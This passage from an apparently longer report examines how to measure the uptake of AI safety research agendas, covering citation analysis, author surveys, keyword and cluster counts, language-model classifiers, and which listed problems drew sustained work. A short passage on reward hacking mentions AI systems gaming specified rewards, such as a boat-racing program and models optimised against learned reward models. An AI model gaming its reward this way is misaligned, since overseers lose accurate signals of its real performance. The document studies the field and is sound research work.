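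## Why citing an agenda does not show that it caused the research

Coding citations shows what authors wrote about an agenda, which may not be what led them to the research. Getting from a reference to a cause takes four steps:

1. The paper cites the agenda.
2. Someone on the team read the agenda, or heard about it, before the team chose the project.
3. What they learned changed the choice.
4. Without the agenda, the team would not have done this research, or would have done it later or differently.

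A reference list shows whether a paper cites an agenda, but not whether the agenda caused the research. Suppose that 100 papers on side effects appear after an agenda, and that the agenda caused 10 of them. Nine of those 10 cite it, but so do 45 of the other 90, because it is the standard reference on the subject. The agenda therefore caused nine of the 54 papers that cite it, or one in six. A citation is good evidence of influence only if researchers who would have done the work anyway seldom cite the agenda, and they have several reasons to cite it.

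### Citing without being influenced

Authors often find a reference after they have chosen the project. Alex Turner, whose doctoral work included a method for limiting side effects, said in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that he starts on a problem when it occurs to him and that checking the literature first "doesn't even enter my mind". He may still have read the 2016 agenda before he started on side effects. When he wrote about them as TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, he opened by quoting the agenda's passage about a robot knocking over a vase. That suggests the agenda helped to set the problem, though he could also have added the quotation last.

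A citation can also lend a project standing. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (Tahamtan and Bornmann, 2019) reviews research on why people cite, including eleven functions that Harwood identified by interviewing authors. Two of these are to show that the author knows the main literature and that the work deals with an important current topic. An agenda by well-known researchers suits both purposes. For example, engineers who have built a more careful warehouse robot might cite such an agenda so that reviewers see broken stock as a recognised research problem and not a maintenance issue.

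Sometimes a reviewer asks for the reference. Suppose a team submits a paper on cautious drones, and a reviewer tells them to discuss safe exploration and cite the 2016 agenda. They add a sentence with the citation a year after finishing the experiments. The published paper doesn't show this, but an evaluator may be able to catch it by comparing the paper with an earlier preprint.

Relabelling is a particular risk with the 2016 agenda because much of the work had already begun. Olah wrote in the announcement that machine learning researchers had "already thought quite a bit about most of these problems". On the day of publication, OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) reported that some of the problems were already going into OpenAI Gym, a collection of environments for testing reinforcement learning. This work began before the agenda was published. If, hypothetically, its developers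 later described it in the agenda's terms and cited the agenda, a coder could easily mistake it for a response. The agenda may still have influenced the work before publication, since OpenAI staff co-wrote it and their colleagues may have seen drafts.

People who write agendas also go on to do the research they called for. When Future of Life Institute (2016) interviewed Amodei that August, he had recently left Google Brain for OpenAI. Christiano also went to OpenAI and eventually ran its language model alignment team, according to an AXRP (2021) interview. A member of that team could write a paper on human feedback that cites the agenda, even though the idea came from a conversation with Christiano rather than from the published list.

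Finally, the agenda and the paper that cites it may have a common cause. Before Amodei and colleagues published their agenda, Open Philanthropy, which some of them advised, had written about the risks of advanced AI. Suppose, hypothetically, that the funder had urged its advisers to write down some open problems and had separately urged a professor to study one of them. The professor would probably cite the agenda, but would have done the same work without it.

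An agenda can also prompt a paper that does not count as uptake. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2020) was, as its title suggests, a response to the 2016 agenda. Raji and Dobbe examined real incidents involving AI systems and argued that the field's vocabulary covers many of them but needs to take in the social setting as well as the technology. They wanted to change how people frame the problems, so a coder who files the paper under one of the agenda's five problems would record the wrong kind of influence.

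### What 9,380 authors said about their references

The best evidence on how often people cite work that didn't influence them comes from outside AI safety. In *How status of research papers affects the way they are read*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2022) asked authors about particular references in their own papers. In early 2018 they emailed 63,049 corresponding authors of papers published in 2015, and 15.0% completed the questionnaire. The data cover 9,380 authors and 17,154 references, mostly to work in 15 fields.

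The main question was how much the reference had influenced the research choices in the paper. The table paraphrases the five answers and adds an invented example of how each might apply to an agenda.

| Score | Influence | Meaning in the survey | What it might look like for an agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very minor | The paper would have been very similar without the reference | The agenda appears in a list of works on AI risk |
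| 2 | Minor | It affected a small part, such as a sentence in the discussion | The authors remark that their result bears on reward hacking |
| 3 | Moderate | It affected an important part, such as an additional analysis | The authors add a test with vases to a finished design |
| 4 | Major | It affected a core part, such as the choice of theory or method | The agenda's account of side effects decides what the method penalises |
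| 5 | Very major | It motivated the entire project | The authors read the agenda and start work on one of its problems |

Teplitskiy and colleagues found that 54% of references had minor influence or less, and only 17.6% had major or very major influence. These figures exclude self-citations and respondents who had seen citation counts as part of an experiment. Even the 17.6% overstates how many references caused a project, because it combines the top two scores, and a reference can supply a project's method without supplying its topic.

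Authors also find many of their references after the research has begun. *Status drives how we cite* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the study, divides a project into five stages. Authors had found 58.2% of their references before the project began or in its early stages, such as design and data collection. They found the other 41.8% during analysis, drafting or peer review, too late to have prompted the project. Some of the 58.2% also came too late, since a team that is collecting data has already chosen its subject. References found before the project scored about a point higher for influence than those found during drafting, and authors gave their lowest quality ratings to references found during peer review.

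How far these results apply to AI safety is uncertain. The 15 fields did not include computer science; the nearest were electrical engineering and telecommunications. Most of the people contacted did not finish the survey, and those who did had to recall decisions made at least two or three years earlier. They may also have wanted to look well read. Teplitskiy and colleagues tested for something like this by showing a random 15% of respondents how often other papers had cited the reference. This lowered their opinion of little-cited papers but had no measurable effect on how much influence they reported. That suggests the wish to look well read did not distort their answers much, but it is little evidence of how accurately they remembered.

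### Famous papers are different, up to a point

The same survey provides the best argument for taking citations of a well-known agenda seriously. Teplitskiy and colleagues estimated that the chance that a new citation marks major or very major influence rises with the number of citations the cited paper already has, from 6.2% at one citation to 15.6% at 1,000 and 20.6% at 10,000. Duede, a co-author, wrote in a summary that the chance rises substantially only for the most cited papers, those with counts in the high hundreds and above.

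The respondents had found famous papers earlier in their projects, had more often heard of them from other people, and knew their contents better, so it makes sense that these papers influenced them more. An agenda with thousands of citations therefore deserves more credit per citation than an obscure one, and many of the papers citing it probably do so for more than politeness. But even when a paper has 10,000 citations, almost four in five new citations to it do not reflect a major influence.

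For a sense of scale, take the invented agenda that had 2,149 citing papers after cleaning. Applying the two higher rates gives

$$0.156 \times 2{,}149 \approx 335 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.206 \times 2{,}149 \approx 443.$$

The range of 335 to 443 papers is only an illustration. The rates apply only to the next citation a paper receives, and the agenda received its early citations when it was still obscure. Adding up the estimated chances from the first citation to the 2,149th gives about 330, slightly below the bottom of the range. The top of the range uses a rate for papers with nearly five times as many citations. The survey also used citation counts from Web of Science, which has narrower coverage than Google Scholar. It covered research literature in general, where a reference can be influential by supplying a method or a theory, and agendas supply few of these.

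Even with better data, the figure would not show what would have happened without the agenda. Suppose a doctoral student sincerely gives the agenda the top score because she chose her topic the day she read it. Had she never read it, her supervisor might have suggested the same topic. Or she might have chosen something else, and another group would have published much the same paper a few months later. Her answer describes how she came to the problem but cannot establish how much research the field would have lost without the agenda.

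### Influence without citation

Counting citations can also miss influence. In the example of 100 papers on side effects, one paper that the agenda caused did not cite it. The sociologist Robert Merton called the loss of citations to well-known ideas "obliteration by incorporation".

*Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science* (Meng, Varol and Barabási, 2023), the study that Physics World reported, measured how often physics papers use an idea without citing its source. The researchers used a topic model to find phrases that experts associate with particular founding papers, such as "quantum discord", and then looked for papers that used the phrase without citing the source. They found these hidden citations in 343 topics. Founding papers had an average of 0.98 hidden citations for every explicit one, and the 1981 paper on cosmic inflation had 8.8. Meng and colleagues call the figures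 for individual papers provisional because their method works on topics. Over 20 years, papers that used a phrase became about 20% less likely to cite its source. In most of the topics they examined closely, around 60% of the papers with hidden citations instead cited another work that cited the original.

Uses of the 2016 agenda's terms without a citation do not justify doubling its citation count. A phrase can substitute for a citation only if it identifies one source, and most of the agenda's terms do not. Researchers were already writing about safe exploration and distributional shift, and "side effects" is ordinary English. "Scalable oversight" is a better candidate because it is more distinctive, but its use shows only that the agenda's wording spread. Researchers may have adopted the phrase after choosing their project, just as they may have added a citation afterward.

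Examples can spread in the same way. On the AXRP podcast (2021), Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, explained side effects by describing an agent that breaks a vase while crossing a room, which she called a "classic toy example". The 2016 agenda uses a very similar example. People who learn about side effects from a talk may remember the vase without knowing that the agenda exists.

### What to ask authors

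Krakovna's interview also shows how much an author can explain that a reference list leaves out. She credited a paper by Armstrong and Levinstein with introducing the idea of comparing what an agent does with what would have happened had it done nothing. She took her first test, in which an agent has to push a box without trapping it in a corner, from the earlier *AI Safety Gridworlds* paper. An evaluator could then ask those papers' authors where they got the problem. If it came from the agenda, the agenda influenced Krakovna's work indirectly, and a citation count would probably have missed that influence.

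A questionnaire can reach more people than interviews, and existing surveys offer some wording. *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021) includes questions on when and how the respondent, "or the co-author who added this reference", first learned of it. The 2020 version of the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues has a separate box for influence on the paper's topic, which is the most relevant kind for an agenda. A questionnaire about an agenda could ask:

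1. How did you come to choose this problem?
2. What were you working on before, and what else did you consider?
3. When did you, or the co-author who added the reference, first learn of the agenda, and from whom?
4. Why did you cite it? Did a reviewer or editor ask you to?
5. Did it change your topic, your method, your wording, or nothing?
6. Had you discussed the problem with any of the agenda's authors, or received money from a funder they advised?
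7. If nobody had published the agenda, what would you have done instead, and would you have reached this problem later?
8. Do you know of anyone else who was about to do the same work?

The evaluator should ask the first two questions before mentioning the agenda, because naming it invites people to include it in their account. It also helps if the person asking has no connection with the agenda's authors or their funders, since a researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to overstate the agenda's influence. The evaluator should send the same questions, except the one about why they cited the agenda, to people who worked on the problem without citing it. Otherwise the survey will miss any influence the agenda had on them.

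Authors' answers may well disagree with the coders' labels. Tahamtan and Bornmann describe a study by Willett that found only limited agreement between authors' reasons for citing and the reasons independent readers attributed to them. Authors know things that the text leaves out, but they also forget things and remember events as more orderly than they were. Dated records can help settle some disagreements. If an author says that the agenda inspired a project, but a grant proposal from the year before the agenda was published describes the same experiments, the proposal is better evidence. Answers to the seventh question are the hardest to check, because people have to guess what would have happened otherwise. A specific answer, such as a half-written proposal on another subject that the team then dropped, is much stronger evidence than a general feeling that the agenda was important.

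## Measuring how much work a topic receives

A survey reaches only the researchers whom the evaluator thinks to ask. To find out how much work a problem received in total, including work by people who had never heard of the agenda, the evaluator has to count papers by topic. Most published counts treat AI safety as one large topic and report its safety share, the percentage of papers in a collection that a study classes as AI safety:

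$$\text{safety share} = 100 \times \frac{\text{safety papers}}{\text{all papers in the collection}}.$$

Published figures range from under 1% to over 8%. To calculate the share for a single listed problem, an evaluator would count only that problem's papers in the numerator. The same sources of error would apply, but with smaller numbers.

### Keyword search

The evaluator chooses a collection of papers and a list of phrases, searches the titles and abstracts for those phrases, and reads some of the papers that matched and some that did not. Reading the matches gives the precision, the percentage of matching papers that are on the topic. Reading the others helps to estimate the recall, the percentage of papers on the topic that the search found. Estimating recall for a rare topic takes a lot of reading, because a random sample of a hundred non-matches may contain no missed papers.

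*Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, 2023) tested a keyword search for AI as a whole, using 104 English and 35 Chinese phrases that researchers at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) had picked by hand. On arXiv, a preprint site where authors label their papers by subject and volunteer editors correct the labels, the search found 62% of the AI papers, and 79% of the papers it returned were about AI. It found only half of the papers from top AI conferences. That figure slightly understates how well the search works, because those conferences accept some papers that are hardly about AI, such as a 2013 study of an anonymous online marketplace. But technical abstracts often contain only obscure terms, which a keyword search can miss, and a search for AI safety papers would have the same difficulty.

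Common words cause the opposite error. In *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), the word "interpretability" alone was useless for counting preprints because it matched almost all of general machine learning. A phrase can also become less specific to safety during the period being counted. In the same source, the count for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, rose from 25 preprints in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. By then the technique was standard practice, so many of the later papers were ordinary machine learning.

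Adding a language model to a keyword search removes many false matches. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences for 114 safety phrases and 102 ethics phrases, and found 11,831 candidates that contained at least one. They then gave the candidates to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in batches of eight and asked whether each paper's main contribution was in safety or ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

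The 41.3% false-positive rate from their keyword test equals 62 out of 150, so the 150 presumably included the test's 75 ethics papers as well as its 75 unrelated ones. If the model's decisions were right, the rate was much lower across the collection, where the keywords wrongly matched 5,389 of about 95,900 irrelevant papers, or 5.6%. Even so, nearly half of the candidates were irrelevant, because almost all the papers in the collection were about something else.

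False matches were also much more common in some sources than others. By keywords alone, safety and ethics made up 11.7% of papers in the main archive of language-processing research and 5.8% of those at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. After the model's check, the shares were 4.1% for the archive and 5.7% for ICLR, reversing their order.

The model received only papers that contained at least one of the phrases, so it missed relevant papers that contained none. Roytburg and Miller used the keywords again to separate safety from ethics. The 2,874 papers that matched only safety phrases made up 2.8% of the whole collection, or 3.4% with the 609 that matched both safety and ethics phrases.

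### Clusters of papers that cite each other

Papers on one subject tend to cite one another even when they use different words. CSET's Map of Science uses these links to group the research literature into clusters. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, searched the map for safety research in four steps:

1. They chose three categories: robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of receiving a fixed one. They based these on a scheme from the AI company DeepMind and on the example topics for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship. They then listed search phrases for each category, leaving out "distributional shift" because it is common in many areas of machine learning.
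2. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the phrases and at least half were about AI.
3. They read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and kept 13 clusters. The rejects included clusters on spelling correction and electronic health records.
4. They read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each of the 13, and kept the eight clusters in which at least 40% of the papers seemed relevant.

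The eight clusters held 15,197 papers. Clusters made up mostly of AI papers held more than 1.9 million, so safety came to about 0.8% of AI research. Some of the 15,197 papers were not about safety. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated percentage of relevant papers gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or about 12,400 with the appendix's lower percentages for two of the clusters.

The great advantage of this method is that a cluster can qualify even if 95% of its papers use none of the search phrases. When Schoeberl and colleagues used clusters to try to recover the papers from top AI conferences, they found 76% of them. But the method includes or excludes whole clusters, so it misses any safety paper in a cluster about something else. For example, Toner and Acharya note that reward-learning papers that use deep reinforcement learning may be in a general cluster on that technique.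 The map also leaves out clusters of fewer than 50 papers, so a new problem with 30 papers would not have its own cluster.

The choice of phrases still matters because it determines which clusters get examined. Toner and Acharya searched for "safe exploration", but they had no phrase for side effects and left out "distributional shift", both of which are also among the five problems in the 2016 agenda. Their results are therefore poor evidence about whether researchers took up either of those two problems. The results also can't show whether the field followed Open Philanthropy's interests, because the categories were partly based on the funder's own topic list.

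Toner and Acharya found the 2016 agenda outside the eight clusters, in a 1,268-paper cluster that did not meet their search criteria. The agenda was the second most cited work there, after Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, a popular book of predictions about machine intelligence. This suggests that the agenda's strongest citation links were to general discussions of AI's future rather than to technical work on its five problems. One cluster assignment is a crude summary of a widely cited paper, but it is a reason not to treat a high citation count as a sign of technical uptake.

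Clusters also change over time, because new papers bring new citations, which can affect how papers are grouped. CSET updated its map in August 2021, before Toner and Acharya had published, and their eight clusters no longer existed in their original form. They listed the closest match for each one in the new map. An evaluator who plans to repeat a count should save the list of papers, because the cluster may no longer exist a year later.

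A simpler way to use citations is to start from known safety papers and look for others that cite them. Corm (2026), in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, collected about 350 papers, found roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models pick out and read about 3,000 that were clearly about safety. As Corm acknowledges, the collection leans towards the starting papers. If those include papers from a particular agenda, the collection will contain too many papers that cite that agenda, and will exaggerate how widely the field cites it.

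### Classification by a language model

A language model can read every abstract in a collection, so the evaluator does not need to filter the collection by keyword first. The evaluator gives the model the codebook with each title and abstract, asks it to choose a category and explain why, and has people check a sample of the answers.

A tracker that went online in 2026 applies this method to all papers since 2019 from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a Chinese model, sorted 55,794 papers into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. It put 2,328 (4.2%) in the safety class, then assigned each of those to one of 17 subdomains, such as interpretability, and scored how central safety was to the paper.

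Silva and Oduro covered the main programmes of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, including the same three. They used two later DeepSeek models. The first screened all 69,290 papers, with instructions to keep unclear cases, because a later check could remove a wrongly included paper but could not recover a lost one. The second applied a much longer prompt to the papers that remained. Using the long prompt on all the papers would have cost about five times as much. They counted 2,182 papers, or 3.1% of the total, as safety papers.

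The rules for borderline cases have a large effect on such a count. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, a study of attacks on an ordinary image classifier belongs to reliability, while a study of attacks on a large language model belongs to safety. If a hundred researchers switch from attacking image classifiers to attacking large language models, the safety count goes up, although the same people are still studying attacks. Some of the growth since 2022 may come from such switches, because researchers throughout machine learning were moving to language models.

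A model's mistakes may also lean in one direction, in which case adding more papers does not average them out. Silva and Oduro ran a sample through a second model, from Google, and one of them read every paper on which the models disagreed. At the screening stage, the models disagreed about whether to keep 30 papers. The first model was wrong about 18 of these, each time by keeping a paper that the human reader would have dropped. It had been instructed to keep doubtful papers, so errors of this kind were expected, and the second stage was there to remove those papers. But nobody read the papers on which the models agreed, so mistakes that both made would have gone unnoticed.

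Classifying papers by their abstracts alone makes relabelling look like growth. If the invented helicopter laboratory began to describe its old work on risk-sensitive control as safety research, a model could start counting its papers even though the work had not changed. Checking the full text of a few such papers, along with earlier ones by the same people, would help show how common this is.

### Why the totals differ

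The table gives each study's share for the whole period it covers and, where available, for its latest single year. The shares for Roytburg and Miller come from their counts.

| Study | Collection | Years | Whole period | Latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toner and Acharya | Clusters made up mostly of AI papers | To 2021 | 0.8% | – |
| ETO, 2024 estimate | English-language AI articles of all kinds | 2017–2022 | About 2% | – |
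| Roytburg and Miller | 12 conferences, with some workshops | 2020–2025 | 2.8% to 3.4% | – |
| Silva and Oduro | Main programmes of ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 3.1% | 6.4% (2025) |
| Three-conference tracker | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2026 | 4.2% | 6.1% (2025), 8.3% (part of 2026) |

Safety's share of conference papers grew to 8% from a lower level than ETO's 2%, so it grew faster than a comparison of those two figures suggests. ETO's 2% is safety's average share of AI research over 2017–2022. The conference share for roughly those years was 0.7%, both in the tracker (114 safety papers among 16,042 from 2019 to 2022) and in Silva and Oduro's counts for 2020 to 2022.

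ETO's figure for those years is higher largely because its definition is broader. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines safety research as anything focused on making AI systems do their intended job with few harmful side effects in real use. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, much of which the two conference studies put in other categories. The definition excludes most work on privacy. It also excludes research agendas, so neither the 2016 nor the 2021 agenda would count.

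ETO's collection, by contrast, lowers the share of safety papers because it includes English-language AI articles from every discipline. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that about 10% of AI research from 2019 to 2024 had a medical application. A paper on finding tumours in scans adds to the total, but safety is unlikely to be its main subject. Machine learning conferences have fewer such applied papers, so the same number of safety papers would make up a larger share.

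The 2% is also a rough estimate. ETO's *Documentation* explains that staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand, then wrote 83 simple, mostly keyword-based rules and used them to train a classifier. Its precision was 73.1% and its recall 79.8%. ETO measured these rates on articles it had gathered as potentially relevant to safety, and precision usually falls when a topic is rarer. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the AI articles that weren't about safety, those mistakes would make up about half of the 2%.

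ETO's estimate of safety's share of AI research has since risen a little. *Still a drop in the bucket*, an update for 2018 to 2023, again put it at about 2%. The latest tables, for 2019 to 2024, give no total for safety, but ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors and says these are 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 safety articles. The same calculation for all AI research gives about 1.85 million articles, which puts safety's share at about 3%. The newer years probably account for some of the increase, but ETO also changed how it processes its data, so the estimates are not strictly comparable.

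The two conference studies agree closely. Both found a safety share of 1.5% in 2023. The tracker reports 4.2% for 2024 and 6.1% for 2025, while Silva and Oduro report 4.0% and 6.4%. This agreement suggests that the method is consistent, but it is weak evidence that the labels are right. The studies used models from the same family, nearly identical classes and many of the same papers, so they probably share mistakes.

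Similar totals can also come from very different sets of papers. Roytburg and Miller's 2.8% is close to Silva and Oduro's 3.1%, but Silva and Oduro's narrower definition excluded most of the Roytburg and Miller safety papers they looked up.

The timing of the growth gives little evidence that either agenda caused it. The conference share was only 1.5% in 2023, seven years after the first agenda and two years after the second, and then more than doubled in a year. The release of ChatGPT in late 2022, which drew worldwide interest to language models, is a more obvious explanation. But these counts may miss earlier uptake, because their narrow definitions leave out much of the work on distributional shift and neither study goes back further than 2019.

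### A checklist for reading a chart of safety research

1. Is it a count or a share? ETO found that annual output of safety articles grew by 312% between 2018 and 2023, while safety remained about 2% of AI research because the whole field was growing.
2. What is in the collection? Conference papers leave out preprints, company reports and forum posts. They also depend on reviewers, so the share could rise because reviewers have become keener on safety papers, even if researchers submit the same proportion as before.
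3. What counts as safety? Look for the rules on robustness, explainability and bias, and check whether moving from image classifiers to language models changes a paper's class.
4. How central does safety have to be? Silva and Oduro's share for the whole period would be 4.6% instead of 3.1% if they had kept every paper that passed the first screening.
5. Is the last year complete? The tracker's 8.3% for 2026 covers ICLR and ICML but not NeurIPS. A fair comparison with 2025 would leave out NeurIPS in both years.
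6. Where does the growth start? The tracker's share grew 25-fold between 2019 and 2026, but 2019 had only nine safety papers. Starting from 2020, the growth is about 12-fold.
7. Who checked the labels? When CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of ETO's articles a second time, the two sets of labels agreed on only 75%. A model trained on such labels will inherit some of that uncertainty.
8. Did the method stay the same throughout? A new model, a redrawn map or a longer keyword list can put a jump in the line. The whole period should be counted again with the new method.
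9. Can you see the papers? The tracker publishes every safety paper with the model's reason for including it. Reading 20 from an early year and 20 from a late one is a quick way to find out whether the label still covers the same kind of work.

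## Which listed problems drew sustained work and which did not

AI safety research as a whole could grow even if almost everyone ignored one of the listed problems, so an evaluator needs a test that separates sustained work on a problem from a few scattered papers. One workable test is whether, in each of five consecutive years, at least two groups with no authors in common published papers that meet the problem's inclusion rule. Five years is longer than most grants last, and requiring two groups prevents one persistent professor from qualifying a problem alone. The test measures uptake regardless of whether the agenda caused it.

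A list of papers taken from surveys and reference lists can show that a problem drew sustained work. To show that a problem did not, the evaluator has to search the whole period under every name for the problem, because the list may have missed papers from years that look empty.

### Side effects

Side effects make a good test case because little work on them existed in 2016. Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising an agent for changing its environment, but warned that a penalty on every departure from the starting state would make the agent resist all change, including changes made by people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna et al., 2018) gives the example of a person eating food, which such an agent would have a reason to prevent because eating is irreversible. The paper's method compares the result of each action with the result of doing nothing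 at that step, and penalises the agent for making other states of the world harder to reach.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), by Alex Turner and co-authors, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. The designer gives the agent several auxiliary goals that have nothing to do with its task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be how well the agent could still pursue goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a_0$ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty is

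$$\sum_i \left| Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0) \right|.$$

The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus this penalty, which the designer rescales and multiplies by a number $\lambda$ that sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose a robot has two auxiliary goals, carrying a vase to the window and reaching the door. If it does nothing, its scores for them are 10 and 4. Going straight through the table that holds the vase changes the scores to 0 and 5, for a penalty of 11. Walking around the table changes them to 10 and 4.5, for a penalty of 0.5. Suppose also that the shortcut earns a reward of 3, the detour earns 2.5, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Leaving out the rescaling, the shortcut is worth 1.9 and the detour 2.45, so the robot takes the detour even though nobody told it not to break the vase.

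Other groups were working on side effects at the same time. In 2018 Zhang, Durfee and Singh published a method in which an agent asks about possible side effects. In 2019 Shah and colleagues had an agent work out what people care about from the state of the room. If the room contains unbroken vases, people have probably taken care not to break them. In 2020 Krakovna's and Turner's groups each had a paper at NeurIPS, and Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar surveyed the subject in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*. In 2021 Zilberstein's group published two more papers, and Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed agents that take account of whether an action is reversible.

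The 2022 work on side effects includes Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, and a workshop paper, *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*. Side effects therefore only just meet the rule for 2018 to 2022, because the thesis includes work that Turner had already published and the workshop paper ends with research suggestions rather than a tested method. The groups were also not entirely separate, since the journal version of the 2020 survey lists Saisubramanian at Oregon State University, where Turner took his doctorate.

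There is less evidence of work on side effects after 2022. Zilberstein's group published another paper in 2023. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites side-effects papers from 2018 to 2023, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) still uses a penalty that relies on Krakovna's comparison with doing nothing. Researchers had not abandoned the method, but only a full search could show whether the problem still meets the rule.

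### The other four problems of 2016

Early examples of reward hacking came from games and simulations, and new forms appeared when language models arrived. Clark and Amodei described the boat-racing program in 2016, and Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind described similar cases in 2020 as "specification gaming". In 2022 Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt studied the effects of wrongly specified rewards. Later that year Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how far developers can optimise a language model against a learned reward model before its true quality starts to fall. Gehrmann's 2025 paper on reward models discusses reward hacking in that setting.

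These papers show continuing interest, but three of the five were co-written by Amodei, Steinhardt or Schulman, who also co-wrote the 2016 agenda. Applying the five-year rule only to other researchers' work would require a new search, because neither of the large conference studies has a category for reward hacking.

Scalable oversight has a much fuller record. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) traces it from three 2018 proposals: debate, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges. The other two divide a hard evaluation into pieces that people can check. Much of the early work came from two of the agenda's own authors, Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote the papers on debate and amplification.

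Many others have since joined them. Overman and Bayati cite a 2022 method in which written principles replace some human judgments, 2024 papers on whether weak models can supervise stronger ones, and a 2025 study of how the chance of successful oversight depends on the gap in ability. Each of the conference studies also counts well over a hundred papers. Scalable oversight almost certainly meets the rule for recent years, though companies had a commercial reason to improve human feedback whether or not they had read an agenda.

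Safe exploration had an established literature before 2016. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* cites a 1999 book on decision-making under constraints, a survey of safe reinforcement learning, and a 2017 method with stability guarantees. Amodei worked on the problem again in 2019, publishing a benchmark for it with Ray and Achiam. Safe exploration probably meets the rule easily, but it might well have done so without the agenda.

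Distributional shift also drew sustained work. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the detection of unusual inputs as an active field with several branches. They cite papers on it by several groups from 2016, 2017, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and a search would very likely find some from 2018.

Recent counts of "AI safety" papers leave out much of this work by classing it as reliability or general machine learning. Silva and Oduro give conservative reinforcement learning as an example of general machine learning that uses safety vocabulary in a different sense. A paper on cautious exploration could easily be classed the same way. Someone who looked only at the papers counted as safety would wrongly conclude that safe exploration and distributional shift had received little research.

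### The four areas of 2021

The areas in the 2021 agenda are so broad that most easily pass the rule. Robustness includes resistance to deliberate attacks, which was already a busy field. Alignment includes value learning and proxy gaming, the agenda's name for reward hacking. Monitoring is harder to track over time because Hendrycks and colleagues used the word for anomaly detection, calibration, honest outputs, backdoors and unexpected capabilities. Current studies divide these among several categories and use "monitoring" for a much smaller one.

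Systemic safety is the hardest to judge. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed two kinds of work under this heading. One was using machine learning for cyber defence, such as detecting intruders and repairing insecure code. The other was building systems that help governments and military commanders make better decisions, by forecasting events or raising considerations they have missed.

Neither conference study has a category for systemic safety. A paper on finding holes in ordinary software would probably count as general machine learning, and its authors might have sent it to a security conference that neither study covers. Both studies have a "strategy and forecasting" category, with eight papers in one and six in the other, but the name suggests research on the future of AI rather than tools that help officials predict wars or epidemics.

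The name is also ambiguous. By 2024 the UK AI Safety Institute was using "systemic AI safety" for work on the contexts in which AI systems operate, which is broader than the 2021 agenda's sense of using machine learning to protect those contexts. A search for the phrase would therefore return work outside the agenda and miss security papers within it.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that there was "very little research on deep learning for cybersecurity", but they also cited a systematic study of machine learning and deep learning for detecting network intrusions. At least one part of the problem therefore had enough papers to review by 2021. A fair count would search security and forecasting publications separately and cover the years both before and after the agenda.

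### What the conference counts show

The table compares the number of papers on each AI safety topic, or subdomain, in the three-conference tracker (2019 to 2026) and in the ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied (2020 to 2025).

| Subdomain | Tracker | Silva and Oduro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Interpretability | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 127 |
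| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) | 286 | 422 |
| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 19 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Agent foundations (theory of how agents reason and choose) | 27 | 37 |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 21 |
| Control (limiting the harm a misaligned model can do) | 9 | 2 |
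| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 6 |
| Model organisms (models built to show a fault, for study) | 5 | 3 |
| Biorisk | 3 | 1 |
| AI welfare | 2 | 1 |

Silva and Oduro also count 91 papers on harm and trustworthiness evaluations and 13 on auditing. The tracker has no separate categories for these topics. Of the five 2016 problems, only scalable oversight has its own row in either study.

Small differences in definition can move hundreds of papers from one category to another. The tracker lists slightly more papers on adversarial robustness than on red-teaming, while Silva and Oduro list more than three times as many on red-teaming as on adversarial robustness. Together, the two categories contain 584 papers in the tracker and 549 in Silva and Oduro's study. The studies seem to agree roughly on how much research concerns attacks but divide it differently between the categories. Judging an agenda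 by the red-teaming row alone could therefore give very different results depending on the study used.

Both studies find hardly any papers on control or model organisms. Neither topic was among the five problems of 2016 or the four areas of 2021, so this does not mean that researchers ignored an old agenda. But it shows how far safety researchers' concerns can differ from what they publish at conferences.

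### A smaller share with more papers

Agent foundations fell from 17.6% of Silva and Oduro's safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. That looks like a collapse until one works out the number of papers:

$$0.176 \times 34 \approx 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.006 \times 1{,}282 \approx 8.$$

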